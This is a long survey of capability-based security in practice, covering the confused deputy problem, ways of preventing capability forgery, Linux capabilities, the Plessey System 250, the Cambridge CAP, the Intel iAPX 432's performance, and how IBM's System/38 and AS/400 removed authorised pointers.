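# Capability-based operating systems, hardware and language runtimes: their record in practice

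## What a capability is, and what counts as success

Capability-based security is a way of controlling what a running program may do. In most operating systems, a program asks for a resource, such as a file, by name, and the system checks whether the user running the program may access it. In a capability system, the program instead presents a capability, which is an unforgeable reference that names the resource and carries the right to perform specific operations on it. A program without a capability for a file cannot write to that file, no matter who started the program. Designers have built processors, operating systems and programming languages this way since the 1960s, usually to give each program only the authority its task needs, a principle called least privilege.

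*Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Levy's *Capability-Based Computer Systems* (1984), traces the word "capability" to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT, who in 1966 described a hypothetical supervisor (the core of an operating system) for a machine running several programs at once. Each computation had a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry pointed to an object and recorded what the computation could do with it, such as read and execute a segment of memory but not write to it. The program referred to an entry by its position in the list. Some earlier computers had protected memory in a similar way. *Capability-Based Addressing* (Fabry, 1974) explains that Dennis and Van Horn extended the scheme to everything the system managed, including processes and input/output devices, and let ordinary programs manipulate access rights explicitly. Fabry valued capabilities as much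 for addressing as for protection, because a capability refers to the same object whichever program uses it, so programs can share the object without first agreeing on a set of names.

### A compiler and a billing file

The common alternative to capabilities is the access control list (ACL), a list kept with a resource of what each user or program may do to it. An incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, shows the difference. Hardy recounts it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), with inessential details changed.

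Tymshare's users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file called STAT in the directory SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its home directory. SYSX also held BILL, the file containing the company's billing information. A user who had learned that file's name gave it as the debugging file, and the compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for output. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

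The user had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf with no way to specify whose authority to use. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The compiler had ambient authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and a request to open a file drew on both. This made the compiler a confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its own authority for a caller who lacks that authority.

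Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could reject any output file in SYSX, but somebody might have a legitimate reason to send output there. It could reject BILL by name, but then programmers would have to change the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared in the directory. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose one of its two authorities before opening a file, but some applications soon needed more than two, and resources other than files had separate mechanisms. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

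Access control lists do not solve this problem. Suppose the staff abolish the licence and give every file a list, so that the compiler can write to STAT but not to BILL. The billing information is safe from this attack, but a user can still name STAT as the debugging file and destroy the statistics, because the compiler must be able to write there.

In a capability system, the compiler starts with one capability, which lets it write to STAT. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a second capability, for the output file. The compiler writes statistics through the first and debugging text through the second, and handles no file names. A user who is not allowed to write to BILL or STAT has no capability for either file to pass to the compiler, and cannot get one by knowing the file's name.

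Passing a capability prevents a narrow but very common error, in which one party names a resource and another party's authority is used to open it. The compiler's code can still be wrong. For example, a careless programmer could send debugging text through the capability for STAT. Miller and colleagues also point out that a program that collects authorities and tries each until one works risks becoming a confused deputy again.

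According to a well-known argument, ACLs and C-lists are equivalent because both can be derived from Butler Lampson's 1971 access matrix, a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. An ACL stores a column and a C-list stores a row, so both appear to contain the same information. Miller and colleagues reply that the matrix is a snapshot that omits how programs name resources and the rules by which entries change. In any ACL system, the list sits with the resource, so a program needs a separate way to name the resource before the system can consult the list. Miller and colleagues also object that ACLs distinguish only between user accounts and cannot give each running program its own authority. That was true of the systems of the time, but it is not inherent in ACLs. Lampson's presentation allowed for individual processes, which Miller and colleagues acknowledge,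 adding that they knew of no implementation that had distinguished between them.

### Four ways to prevent forgery

A capability gives no protection if programs can make their own. *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures*, another chapter of Levy's book, stresses that the machines it surveys had no privileged mode, and that even the operating system's powers came from the capabilities it held. Designers have found four ways to stop programs from making capabilities.

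One way to stop programs from forging capabilities is to keep them in tables that only the kernel, the operating system's most trusted part, can alter. Hydra, a research system of the 1970s, worked this way. The program holds a small number, usually called a handle or descriptor, that picks out an entry in its own table. Making up numbers gains the program nothing, because each one either fails or picks out something the program could already use. Capabilities must be stored apart from ordinary data, which is inconvenient for programmers, who like to mix pointers and data in one structure.

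Tagged memory lets a program store capabilities anywhere among its data instead of in separate tables. The hardware uses extra bits to mark which words in memory are valid capabilities, and ordinary instructions cannot produce a marked word. IBM's System/38 of the late 1970s used tags, as do the much later CHERI processors. Fabry predicted in 1974 that tags would win, arguing that the advantages of separate tables were all technological while some of their disadvantages were intrinsic. Ten years later, Levy found that separate tables had so far dominated. He thought this was probably because compilers for high-level languages could hide the tables' awkwardness from programmers.

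A programming language can also protect capabilities from forgery if it has no operation that turns a number into a reference to an object. Code can then use an object only if it created that object or received a reference to it from other code. Such references are called object capabilities, and languages such as E and Hardened JavaScript rely on them. This protection depends on the compiler and runtime, and it does not extend to code outside their control.

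In the last method, the capability is a number too long to guess, and whoever presents it gets access. This method needs no protected table or special language. Amoeba, a distributed operating system, used such "password capabilities". They are easy to send between machines, but because they are ordinary data, the system cannot detect when one program passes them to another.

In 1984 W. E. Boebert published an argument that others cited for years against capabilities in general. In his example, secret programs may read public memory but must not write to it. A public program stores its own capability for writing to public memory in that memory. A secret program reads the capability and can then copy secrets down to the public level. Miller and colleagues accept this reasoning for any system that cannot distinguish moving a capability from moving data. If the kernel or language runtime does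 distinguish them, it can let the secret program read public data but not fetch capabilities from public memory, so the secret program never gets the capability to write there. Most capability systems make this distinction, and some password systems prevent the attack in other ways.

### Passing authority on

Delegation means giving a capability to another program, as the compiler's user does with the debugging file. In an object-capability system, the giver needs a capability for the recipient as well as one for the resource, because messages travel only along capabilities. This makes confinement possible, because authority cannot pass into or out of a program if no chain of capabilities connects it to the outside.

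Attenuation means passing on a weaker capability than the one held. Dennis and Van Horn's design already included an instruction for this. A computation with full rights over a memory segment could grant a subordinate computation the right to execute the segment but not to read or write it, and could never grant more rights than it had. Where the built-in rights are too coarse, a programmer can instead pass a small object that forwards some requests to the original and rejects others. The compiler's user might pass an object that accepts new lines of debugging text but cannot be used to read or erase old ones.

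An intermediary of this kind also allows revocation. The user passes the compiler a forwarder in place of the file and keeps a switch that turns the forwarder off. Once it is off, the compiler still has its capability, but neither that capability nor any copy given to a helper program provides access to the file. David Redell described the technique in 1974. Miller and colleagues answer the frequent complaint that nobody can revoke a capability by pointing out that the access it gives can be revoked, even though the capability itself cannot.

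### Pure and hybrid systems

In a pure capability system, capabilities are the only source of authority, while a hybrid also keeps a conventional interface. Ordinary Unix comes close to having capabilities without being built on them. Its file descriptors are entries in a kernel table, and one process can pass them to another. But a process normally obtains a descriptor for a file by calling `open()` with the file's name, and the kernel grants or refuses the request based on the user's identity. Unix also uses an ACL to control access to the socket, or communication channel, through which processes exchange descriptors.

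Hardy wrote that some systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms had suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained from the combined advantages. He was senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind the capability system KeyKOS, so he had a stake in the question. He also reported that capability systems at Key Logic were usually smaller than equivalent ACL systems and had excellent performance, but he gave no figures.

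*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) takes the opposite position, presenting its extension of Unix as a "hybrid UNIX/capability operating system". A program using Capsicum can open the files and connections it needs with its ordinary authority, then enter a mode in which it can reach outside resources only through the descriptors it holds. The hybrid design is attractive in practice because a pure system has to distribute every capability from an initial stock when the machine starts, and existing Unix programs are written to find resources by name.

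### Linux "capabilities"

Linux has a feature called capabilities that is neither pure nor hybrid in this sense, because it contains no references at all. Unix traditionally let the superuser, root, bypass all the kernel's permission checks. Since version 2.2, according to the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)*, Linux has divided that power into separate units that administrators and programs can switch on and off for each thread of execution. A thread with CAP_NET_ADMIN may configure network interfaces, administer the firewall and change routing tables. The flag does not identify any particular interface or table. When the thread attempts such an operation, the kernel checks whether the flag is on, and the thread presents nothing. That is ambient authority in smaller pieces. (Linux also has an "ambient" set of these flags, but there the word refers to flags that survive when an unprivileged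 program starts.)

The flags form a fixed list, which currently has room for at most 64, so they cannot express a right over one particular file. The name comes from POSIX.1e, a draft standard that its sponsors withdrew. Reducing root's power is still sensible, since an attacker who takes over a program with only a few flags may do less damage than one who takes over root, though how much less depends on the flags. According to the Linux manual, CAP_SYS_ADMIN could plausibly be called "the new root", because kernel developers have attached a large share of all checks to it.

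The shared name has confused developers in practice. Developers moving OpenStack, a set of services for running computing clouds, from Linux to FreeBSD asked which Capsicum rights corresponded to five Linux capability flags. A reply on the FreeBSD mailing list, *Re: Linux capabilities to Capsicum* (2022), explained that the two mechanisms had little in common beyond the word, and that the five flags together amounted to full root power. For instance, a program with CAP_SYS_PTRACE can attach to init, the unrestricted process that starts the rest of the system, and make it run arbitrary code. The Linux feature is usually classified as a privilege-reduction tool, which removes part of a process's ambient authority.

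### Four questions

Capability systems have succeeded and failed in different respects, and four questions keep those respects apart.

One measure of success is whether the system shipped in a product. Dennis and Van Horn's supervisor was a design on paper. A working prototype is better evidence because it shows that the mechanism can run, but only a product is tested by customers who have existing programs, budgets and alternatives.

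One measure of success is how widely a system was used and for how long. A count of installations alone would not distinguish a system that served one specialised market for decades from one that reached millions of machines and was dropped in the next release.

Success depends partly on whether application programmers worked with capabilities, or only the system's authors did. If a compiler or compatibility layer hides capabilities, they can still protect the boundaries that the system's authors drew, but they cannot help inside an application whose programmer never decides which part should hold which authority. For example, somebody has to rewrite Hardy's compiler to accept a capability instead of a file name.

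Judging success also means asking whether capabilities stayed the only source of authority or the builders added identity checks. Miller and colleagues cite researchers who added access checks to capability designs, and argue that the problems these checks were meant to fix did not exist. Commercial builders did something similar. Levy notes that some references on the System/38 required a search of the user's profile. If a program needs both a capability and the right identity, the check only narrows access, which an administrator may have good reason to want. But if identity can replace the capability, the system again has ambient authority.

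## Capability hardware of the 1970s and 1980s

In a capability computer, the processor has to find a capability, check it and turn it into an address whenever a program refers to memory. Engineers at Plessey, the University of Cambridge and Intel each divided this work differently between programs and hardware, and it slowed their machines by different amounts. The best known, Intel's iAPX 432, was so slow that many people blamed capabilities themselves.

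### The Plessey System 250

Plessey, a British manufacturer, built the System 250 to control telephone exchanges. *Architectural Features of System 250* (England, 1972) describes it as a multiprocessor system for reliable real-time operation. According to *The Plessey System 250*, a chapter of Levy's book, it was the first working computer to use capability addressing and the first such computer sold by a commercial manufacturer. Plessey had not originally planned to use capabilities. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge, who had learned about them on visits to the University of Chicago, sent a draft of his book on time-sharing to Plessey's Jack Cotton, who adopted the idea.

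Plessey wanted a mean time between failures of 50 years, and engineers had to be able to repair and upgrade the system while it was running. Up to eight processors shared up to eight memory modules, so a faulty processor could damage another's work. Capabilities limited the damage because a processor could reach only the segments (blocks of memory) that the running program held capabilities for.

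A program on the System 250 had to load a capability into one of eight capability registers before using it. In memory, the capability took up 24 bits, of which 8 recorded rights and 16 gave a position in a System Capability Table shared by all the processors. The load instruction looked up that position and put the segment's address and length in the register with the rights. Later instructions named the register and an offset. The processor added the offset to the segment's address and checked that the result lay inside the segment and that the rights allowed the operation. Because the register already held the address, length and rights, the processor did not need to consult the table again.

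A program called a procedure in another protected part of the system through an "enter" capability, which let it start the procedure but not use the capabilities behind it. The call instruction saved two of the caller's capability registers and reloaded them with capabilities for the procedure's code and for its own list of capabilities. It did not clear the general-purpose registers. This made passing arguments fast, but the procedure could also use any capability the caller had forgotten there, and the caller could use any that the procedure left behind when it returned. Programmers could clear the registers themselves, which Levy considers an unusual burden to put on the caller.

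The designers found that capabilities helped them structure the operating system as well as contain faults. The address checks also caught many software errors. But capabilities made some hardware errors more dangerous. A one-bit error in an ordinary virtual address is unlikely to harm anything outside one process, but an error in a capability can affect any process, so all the hardware that held or moved capabilities needed careful error checking. Levy thinks the machine probably owed whatever success it had to its simplicity, which its narrow purpose made possible. British military communications systems were still using it when he wrote in 1984.

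### The Cambridge CAP

Wilkes and Roger Needham began building a capability machine at Cambridge in 1970, and it was running by 1976. *The Cambridge CAP Computer*, also from Levy's book, explains that they hid the capability registers from programmers. A program gave an address identifying a capability and an offset, and the processor's microprogram, the low-level code that carries out instructions, loaded the registers as needed.

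A capability in CAP pointed to an entry in the process's own list. That entry pointed to a capability held by the parent process, which pointed to an entry in the parent's list, and so on up to the Master Coordinator process, whose list held the real memory addresses. User programs ran one level below the Master Coordinator, so reaching a word in memory could take four extra memory references. At each step the hardware kept only the rights that both entries allowed. A parent could therefore write directly into its child's tables without giving the child any access that the parent lacked, and CAP needed no privileged mode.

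CAP avoided repeating this search by keeping recently used capabilities and their memory addresses in the 64 registers of a "capability unit". If the unit held the right capability, it checked the access and went straight to memory. The unit also had to hold capabilities for the lists themselves, including the parent process's, so a deep tree of processes would have filled it.

CAP's designers concluded that they had greatly overemphasised the tree. They used only two levels of it, but the system still resolved every capability through a mechanism designed for many. Sharing was also difficult because each capability referred to one process's list, so a process could not simply copy it to another.

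Protected procedures were more useful. The call instruction replaced 5 of the 16 capability segments that a program could use, without switching to another process. Most of the operating system ran this way inside each user's process, which avoided a queue for the Master Coordinator. But the operating system made little use of protected procedures to guard individual objects, because each new object needed its own instance of the procedure, which took time and space to create. Herbert's *A Microprogrammed Operating System Kernel* (1978) describes his replacement kernel for CAP, which ran in the microprogram. He argued that kernels written as ordinary software were clumsy because even trivial operations required a slow kernel call. His kernel corrected some of CAP's problems and gave objects names valid across the whole system.

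### The Intel iAPX 432

Intel began designing the iAPX 432 in 1975, hoping to put a system much like Hydra on silicon. According to *The Intel iAPX 432*, Levy's chapter on the machine, designing and laying out the chips took more than 100 person-years. Progress was so slow that Intel designed a simpler processor, the 8086, to sell until the 432 was ready. The 432 appeared in 1981. Intel expected programmers to use Ada, a high-level language, and also wrote the machine's operating system in Ada, as *iMAX* (Kahn, Corwin and colleagues, 1981) describes.

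Everything the 432 managed was an object, including the processors, and programs reached every object through capabilities, which Intel called access descriptors. Each segment had separate parts for data and capabilities, and ordinary data instructions could not access the capability part. Even the operating system's process-management code could control processes only because it held a capability for creating and manipulating process objects.

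Suppose that a program wanted one byte from a table of prices. Its instruction gave the position of a capability and an offset into the table. In the worst case, the processor then took these steps:

1. It read the capability, which contained access rights and two 12-bit numbers.
2. It used the first number to find an entry in the Object Table Directory, which served the whole system. The entry gave the location of an object table.
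3. It used the second number to find the segment's 16-byte descriptor in that object table. The descriptor contained the segment's address and length.
4. It checked the rights and the offset, and read the byte.

This could take four memory references for a single byte. Levy points out that, apart from fetching the capability, the work was similar to the table lookups in conventional virtual memory, and the chip kept a few recent translations in small caches. But the 432 had no general-purpose registers for a program's working data. If the position of the price was stored in another segment, the processor also had to find that segment.

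A procedure call required more work. Procedures belonged to modules called domains, and a caller could hold a capability for only the public part of a domain. On a call, the hardware set up a "context object" in which the procedure would run. In this object, the hardware recorded where execution should start and stored capabilities for the procedure's constants, the context to which it should return, and the whole domain. The domain capability covered the private part too, so the procedure could use data that its caller could not reach. The caller left its arguments in a reserved area of its own context, and the new context contained a capability for that area.

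When a procedure returned, the system could discard the short-lived objects the procedure had created. A surviving capability for one of those objects would have been dangerous because it might later refer to a new object in the same place. The hardware therefore recorded how deep in the chain of calls each object was created, and prevented a capability for it from being stored in any segment that would outlive the object.

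On early prototypes of the Intel 432, a call took 300 microseconds, partly because the hardware had to allocate memory for each context. In a later version, the operating system prepared a chain of contexts in advance, which along with other changes cut the time to less than 100 microseconds. Smith (2015), in *Resurrecting the Intel iAPX-432 32-bit microprocessor*, counts the prepared contexts among several significant improvements in Release 3.0 of the architecture, but says they were not enough and came too late. By 1983, universities and customers had just over 100 systems, very few for a microprocessor. Levy partly blames the commercial failure on Intel's marketing the 432 before the hardware and software were ready.

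### Why the 432 was slow

In *A Performance Evaluation of the Intel iAPX 432* (1982), Paul Hansen and colleagues at Berkeley ran four small programs on the 432, a VAX-11/780 minicomputer, Motorola's 68000 and Intel's 8086. They found the 432 slower than the other machines. One program computed Ackermann's function, which consists almost entirely of procedure calls, one of the 432's slowest operations. *The complex history of Intel i960 RISC* (2023) describes the 432's performance as dismal, much worse than that of its competitors and even the 8086.

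These comparisons could not separate the slowdown caused by capabilities from that caused by everything else in the 432. Robert Colwell, Edward Gehringer and Douglas Jensen tried to do so in *Performance Effects of Architectural Complexity in the Intel 432* (1988), using a simulator to change parts of the design and measure the effects. According to Smotherman's summary in *Intel 432 (1975-1985)*, they estimated that weaknesses in the compiler reduced the processor's throughput by 25 to 35 per cent and poor choices in the instruction set reduced it by another 5 to 10 per cent, losses that were not inherent in the object model.

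The compiler's main fault was giving every function its own protected environment, which, as *Revisiting the Intel 432* explains, made every function call a context switch. The instruction set also limited the constants in instructions to 0 and 1, because Intel's designers thought those two would meet nearly every need. A program had to fetch any other constant from memory.

Colwell and colleagues also wrote that the 432 would have been faster with registers for local data, wider buses, a cache for access descriptors and an instruction for clearing memory. One of the buses they wanted to widen carried microinstructions between chips, because Intel had put instruction decoding on one chip and execution on another. They estimated that even with the corrections and additions, the 432's style of object orientation would reduce performance by a factor of two to three.

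The object model therefore slowed the 432 considerably, though it was not the only reason for the machine's poor performance. It slowed programs by a factor of two or three, while the compiler's 35 per cent loss of throughput made them take about one and a half times as long. But the factor of two or three covers all of Intel's object machinery, including the contexts, so it does not measure the time taken to check a capability. The System 250 also checked every memory access against a capability, using a register that the program had already loaded.

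In postings from 1995 that Smotherman reproduces, Colwell wrote that the 432 was slow because it "got some basic things wrong", and that the slowness was not inherent in its design philosophy. He also disagreed with the computer designer Gordon Bell, who had blamed the addressing scheme. The address cache had only four entries, and a miss led to a long search through tables, but Colwell had not seen the crippling effect Bell expected.

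*Revisiting the Intel 432* accepts Colwell's measurements but argues that he blamed the object model too little. According to the paper, the model took up so much of the chips that Intel had to leave out ordinary registers and caches for data and instructions. Smith thinks the limits of chip manufacturing in the late 1970s forced some of the bad choices, while others came from inadequate or flawed analysis. Larger chips would have eased any shortage of space, but the compiler's waste was avoidable even on the chips Intel had.

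### A new benchmark in 2026

In May 2026, Hackaday's *Just How Bad Was The Intel IAPX432?* reported a test that seemed to contradict the 432's reputation for slowness. A hobbyist known as MarkTheQuasiEngineer built a computer around the two processor chips and wrote a program by hand to calculate 2,048 digits of pi. An 8086 running the same algorithm took 2.5 times as long. He suggested that the 432 performed poorly more because of its compiler than its basic design.

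The result shows that the chips could do arithmetic at a respectable speed when a skilled programmer avoided their slow features, but not how fast they ran ordinary software. The programmer chose direct addressing, and explained in a comment that the program ran in a single context. It therefore avoided the repeated context switches that were the compiler's main fault. David Chisnall, a researcher who has worked on CHERI, made a similar objection in *Just How Bad Was The Intel IAPX432?*, a discussion started by spc476. He suspected that calculating pi was a misleading test because it is almost entirely arithmetic and involves no memory management. The 432 also had instructions for 32-bit integers, which may have helped it in this test against the 8086, a 16-bit processor.

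The benchmark fits Colwell's finding that the compiler wasted a great deal of time, but provides little evidence about his estimate for the object model. Testing that estimate would require a program of many small modules that often call one another and create objects, run in two versions, one compiled with Intel's compiler and one carefully written by hand.

A commenter on Hackaday who claimed to have worked at Intel during the project thought the real problem was frequent calls between domains. He said he had also led the design of a successful Honeywell system that used domains, and had limited the overhead by choosing their boundaries himself and writing the operating system in machine language. His account is unverified, but *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* makes a related point. If calls are slow, programmers may avoid dividing their software into small domains, even though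 capabilities are meant to encourage this.

### The effect on later processors

Intel intended the 8086 as a stopgap until the 432 was ready, but it led to the x86 processors that most computers use today. The 432 disappeared from the market. Researchers kept discussing it, and Colwell complained that it had become the favourite target of anyone with a point to make.

Supporters of reduced instruction set computing (RISC) found the 432 easy to criticize because they wanted processors to provide simple, fast instructions that compilers could combine. According to Chisnall, the 432 tried to support the constructs of high-level languages directly, without its designers working closely enough with the compiler team, while RISC supplied building blocks. *Instruction Sets and Beyond*, by Colwell, Hitchcock and colleagues, objects to judging processors by labels such as RISC and argues that designers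 should ask which functions belong in hardware and which in software.

The 432's failure strengthened the case against putting elaborate operating system functions into processors, and made it easy to dismiss capabilities along with the other functions. The personal computer also gave Intel a strong commercial reason to stay compatible with the 8086, whatever the merits of capabilities, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. In 1984 Levy still thought there was probably no inherent reason for a capability machine to be slower than a conventional one. IBM was already selling the System/38, which became the commercial survivor of this generation.

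Some designers tried to keep the protection while reducing its overhead. Karger (1988), in *Improving security and performance for capability systems*, applied ideas from RISC to capability machines. He worked on making calls between domains faster by matching how registers were saved and cleared to the level of trust between the two sides, so that not every call needed full protection. At Intel, Lai and Pollack (1991), in *Type management and control in an object oriented memory protection mechanism*, patented a design that combined access descriptors and an object table with page tables, the usual basis of virtual memory. The much later CHERI processors keep capabilities in registers, as the System 250 did, and check them in the same instruction that reads or writes memory.

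## IBM System/38 and AS/400

IBM announced the System/38 in 1978 and delivered the first machines in 1980, a year before Intel's 432 appeared. Customers could at first program this business computer only in COBOL and RPG III, two languages for commercial data processing. *The IBM System/38*, Levy's chapter on the machine, calls it interesting that IBM put such an advanced architecture into such a traditional market. The System/38's descendants are still in use, but IBM removed capabilities from customers' programs within three years of launching the machine's successor, the AS/400, in 1988.

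### Objects behind a machine interface

IBM wanted to be able to redesign the hardware without making customers rewrite their programs. Compilers for the System/38 therefore produced instructions for an abstract machine, defined by what IBM calls the Machine Interface (MI). When a programmer created a program, the system translated these instructions into lower-level code for the actual hardware and stored the result in a program object, which other programs could call but not inspect.

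The MI had 14 types of system object, including programs, message queues, user profiles and "contexts", which were directories of names. Each type had its own instructions. A program could create a queue or put a message on it, but could not access the bytes that represented it. To find out how the system had set up a queue, the program asked for a template, a structure with fixed fields that the system filled in. IBM could therefore change the internal layout of queues as long as the template stayed the same.

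All these objects lived in a single-level store, one address space covering both main memory and disk. A program used an object on disk as if it were in memory, and the system moved the data when necessary. *Frank Soltis Discusses A Possible Future for Single-Level Storage* (Woodie, 2020) reports a 2020 conference talk in which Soltis, one of the machine's architects, explained the reasons for this design. IBM's first mainframe with virtual memory needed about a thousand instructions to switch between users. On the System/38, Soltis said, the processor just branched to another location in the store.

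Programs on the System/38 shared one address space, so a program that could make up addresses could have reached any user's data. Soltis gave this as the reason for packaging everything in objects and reaching them through protected pointers. Conventional computers had less need for unforgeable references because they kept users apart with separate address spaces.

System/38 addresses were 64 bits long, and the system never reused an object's identifying number. The hardware handled only 48 of those bits, so the low-level code stored the other 16 in a header beside the object and compared them with the pointer on access. If they differed, the original object no longer existed and the access failed. The system could therefore delete an object without searching for leftover pointers to it or restricting where programs could store them, as the 432 did.

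With the single-level store, programs no longer dealt with the disk, so database programmers also had no way to ask the system to write a record there immediately when they wanted to. IBM's operating system for the System/38 partly made up for this by letting programmers specify how often the system should back up a particular object.

### Tagged pointers

A System/38 pointer took up 16 bytes, or four 32-bit words, and could sit anywhere among a program's ordinary data. Each word occupied 40 bits of physical memory, with 32 for data, 7 for an error-correcting code and 1 for a tag. When a program stored a pointer with a pointer instruction, the hardware set the tags on all four words. Ordinary instructions could read the pointer, but if one changed any part of it, the system cleared the tag on the changed word and the pointer stopped working.

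Pointers also had to start at a multiple of 16 bytes. Without this rule, a program could have used the second half of one pointer and the first half of the next as a pointer that the system had never issued, because all four words were tagged.

The system also had to preserve the tags on disk. A page contained 512 bytes and therefore at most 32 pointers, so 32 bits were enough to record where the pointers were. The system stored those bits in unused space inside the first pointer on the page, and a small header recorded that pointer's position. The hardware rebuilt the tags when it read the page back into memory.

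### From a name to an object

Suppose a clerk runs a program that adds customers' orders to a queue named ORDERS. The program starts with a pointer that contains only this name. When it first uses the pointer, the system searches, in order, the contexts that the clerk's name resolution list points to. It finds ORDERS in one of them and replaces the name in the pointer with the queue's unique identifier. A programmer can make the same program use a test queue by putting a different context first on the list.

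The program then executes an instruction to put an order on the queue. The machine checks that the pointer is aligned and has all four tags. The next step depends on whether the pointer is authorised.

An unauthorised pointer identifies the queue but contains no rights. The machine first looks in the queue's header for rights the owner has given to everybody. If those do not allow the operation, it looks in the clerk's user profile, which lists the objects the clerk owns or may use and the operations permitted on each. If the clerk passes the pointer to a colleague's process, the machine checks the colleague's profile instead. The authority therefore comes from whoever is running the program, as in a system based on access control lists.

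An authorised pointer contained the access rights, so the machine did not check the user's profile when a process used it. This made the pointer a capability in the full sense. A process could create one with the RESOLVE SYSTEM POINTER instruction, but only if its user had "object management" authority over the object being pointed to, and the pointer could not contain rights that the user lacked. The process could then pass the pointer to other processes, which could use it too.

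The difference matters if the queue's owner later removes the right to add orders from the clerk's profile. An unauthorised pointer fails the next time the clerk's program uses it, but an authorised pointer keeps working until somebody deletes the queue. IBM let owners choose authorised pointers where speed mattered more than revocation.

Unauthorised pointers made sharing harder. Levy gives the example of a user who builds a tree of memory segments and wants to pass part of it to other processes. With capabilities, the user could pass a pointer to the top of the tree, but unauthorised pointers also required the user to grant every recipient's profile access to every segment.

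Profile adoption also made confused deputies possible. This feature let a program's owner specify that the program should run with the owner's profile as well as the caller's. IBM provided it so that a program could use private data on behalf of callers who had no access to that data, but the program, like the compiler at Tymshare, then had two sources of authority. If a caller supplied an unauthorised pointer to an object that only the owner could change, the program could change it for the caller by mistake.

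### Why IBM removed authorised pointers

The AS/400's operating system, OS/400, supported authorised pointers at first. According to the usual account, IBM removed them in Version 1 Release 3 because it had come to see the irrevocable rights they carried as a security liability.

Soltis gave a different reason in 1998, saying that IBM had to take the capabilities out of pointers "for all user code" to get C2 certification. He was responding to Simon Coulter, who had written on a mailing list for AS/400 users that the machine's pointers were really capabilities. In the reply, which John Carr posted to the list, Soltis said that this had been true of the System/38 but concluded that the AS/400 was not a capability-based machine. C2, a class in the US Defense Department's criteria for evaluating secure computers, required control over which individual users could access an object and a way for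 administrators to audit security-related events.

Certification came well after IBM removed authorised pointers in OS/400 Version 1 Release 3. That release must predate Version 2, which became available in May 1991 according to IBM's product description. The same description lists a new security level, 50, designed for a C2 evaluation, among the additions in Version 2 Release 3 of December 1993. The Four Hundred, a newsletter for users of these machines, also credits level 50 with enabling the system to meet the C2 requirements. IBM therefore removed the pointers at least two and a half years before it shipped the release intended for evaluation.

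The two explanations are compatible if IBM was already preparing for C2. An owner who withdrew a user's access could not be sure that the user had lost it, because an authorised pointer might still exist. The MI had an instruction to list the users authorised to use an object, but the list would not have shown a process that had received an authorised pointer from somebody else. Both problems would have been hard to justify to an evaluator checking control over individual users' access. Most likely, irrevocable rights were the defect and C2 gave IBM a strong reason to correct it, although Soltis did not say which requirement he meant.

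IBM's description of Release 3 also lists a new security level 40, at which the system stopped any user program that tried to use unsupported interfaces or MI instructions. According to The Four Hundred, the release also introduced program validation, which checks whether somebody has altered a translated program. These changes made the profile checks more dependable, because a program that could bypass the supported interfaces might have avoided the checks too.

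IBM could in principle have kept capabilities and made them revocable, for instance with Redell's forwarders. KeyKOS, another commercial system with a single-level store, handled revocation within its capability design. But a forwarder adds a step to each access, and Levy notes that this generally gave revocation a high overhead in capability systems. IBM already had a working alternative, the user profile. Removing authorised pointers extended a check the machine already made on many accesses, and it gave administrators one place to look up a user's rights.

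C2 mattered to IBM for years afterwards. Fishel, an IBM employee, said in a 2000 mailing-list post that the AS/400 had gone through five evaluations, which had helped IBM find and fix security problems.

### What remained

IBM removed capabilities only from user code. Soltis wrote in 1998 that the operating system still used them. MC Press Online's *A close study of i5/OS Machine Interface (MI) pointers* describes a later version of the system and lists nine kinds of authority that a pointer can contain, such as the rights to insert and delete. Only system programs and the internal code beneath the MI can store these authorities in a pointer.

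The tagged pointers survived too. In version 7.3 of IBM i, as the operating system is now called, the functions documented in IBM's *_RSLOBJ() and _RSLOBJ2()* look up an object by name and return a 16-byte tagged pointer. The object types are also recognisable. IBM's *Resolve System Pointer (RSLVSP)* explains that programs can find user profiles and certain device descriptions only through a special machine context, a restriction that Levy described in 1984.

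In 1995 IBM moved the AS/400 to PowerPC processors and had to add tags, which the PowerPC family lacked. *The PowerPC AS Tagged Memory Extensions* reconstructs the design from public sources, because IBM never documented it. Industry-standard modules replaced the System/38's memory, which had an extra bit for each word. IBM fitted the tags into the error-correcting code that its servers already used, so they need no extra storage. Each software-visible tag covers 16 bytes. In a special processor mode, one instruction loads 16 bytes along with their tag, and another stops the program if the tag is missing.

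The processor alone does not prevent forgery, because any program that can run machine code of its own choosing can set a tag, even without special privileges. IBM i is protected because its customers' compilers produce MI instructions, which IBM's translator turns into machine code that always checks pointers and never creates a false one. The tags make these checks fast, but they can be trusted only because of the translator. This protection is more like that of a safe programming language than that of a machine whose hardware stops all code from forging capabilities. Program validation is therefore valuable, since anyone who could patch a translated program could forge pointers.

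The processor also helps the translator check bounds. IBM i divides much of its memory into 16-megabyte segments, and in the special mode the hardware stops a program if adding an offset to an address would take it into another segment, so the translator does not have to insert its own check each time. Steve Richter, commenting on Woodie's article, complained that the fixed segment size limited the length of strings and made it harder to load large amounts of data.

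### Commercial life

The trade press estimated that IBM sold about 20,000 System/38s in the first five years. The machine was expensive and did not displace the cheaper IBM computers it was meant to replace, but its high profit margin made it worthwhile. The AS/400 sold much better. IBM i now runs on the same Power servers as Linux and AIX, IBM's version of Unix. The Four Hundred has reported that its autumn 2026 updates are on schedule.

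The machine interface contributed to this long life. When IBM changed processors, the system could retranslate a program's stored MI instructions for the new hardware, so some System/38 programs can still run. Many software vendors, however, had stripped those instructions from their products, so their customers needed new copies. Soltis wrote in 1998 that IBM could also adopt larger addresses without any changes to user code.

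The commercial success is harder to attribute to capabilities. COBOL and RPG programmers referred to objects by name, and the system turned the names into pointers. From the start, the System/38 used user profiles as well as capabilities as a source of authority. The strongest evidence is that IBM removed capabilities from user code early in the AS/400's life, and the product line has lasted more than three decades since.

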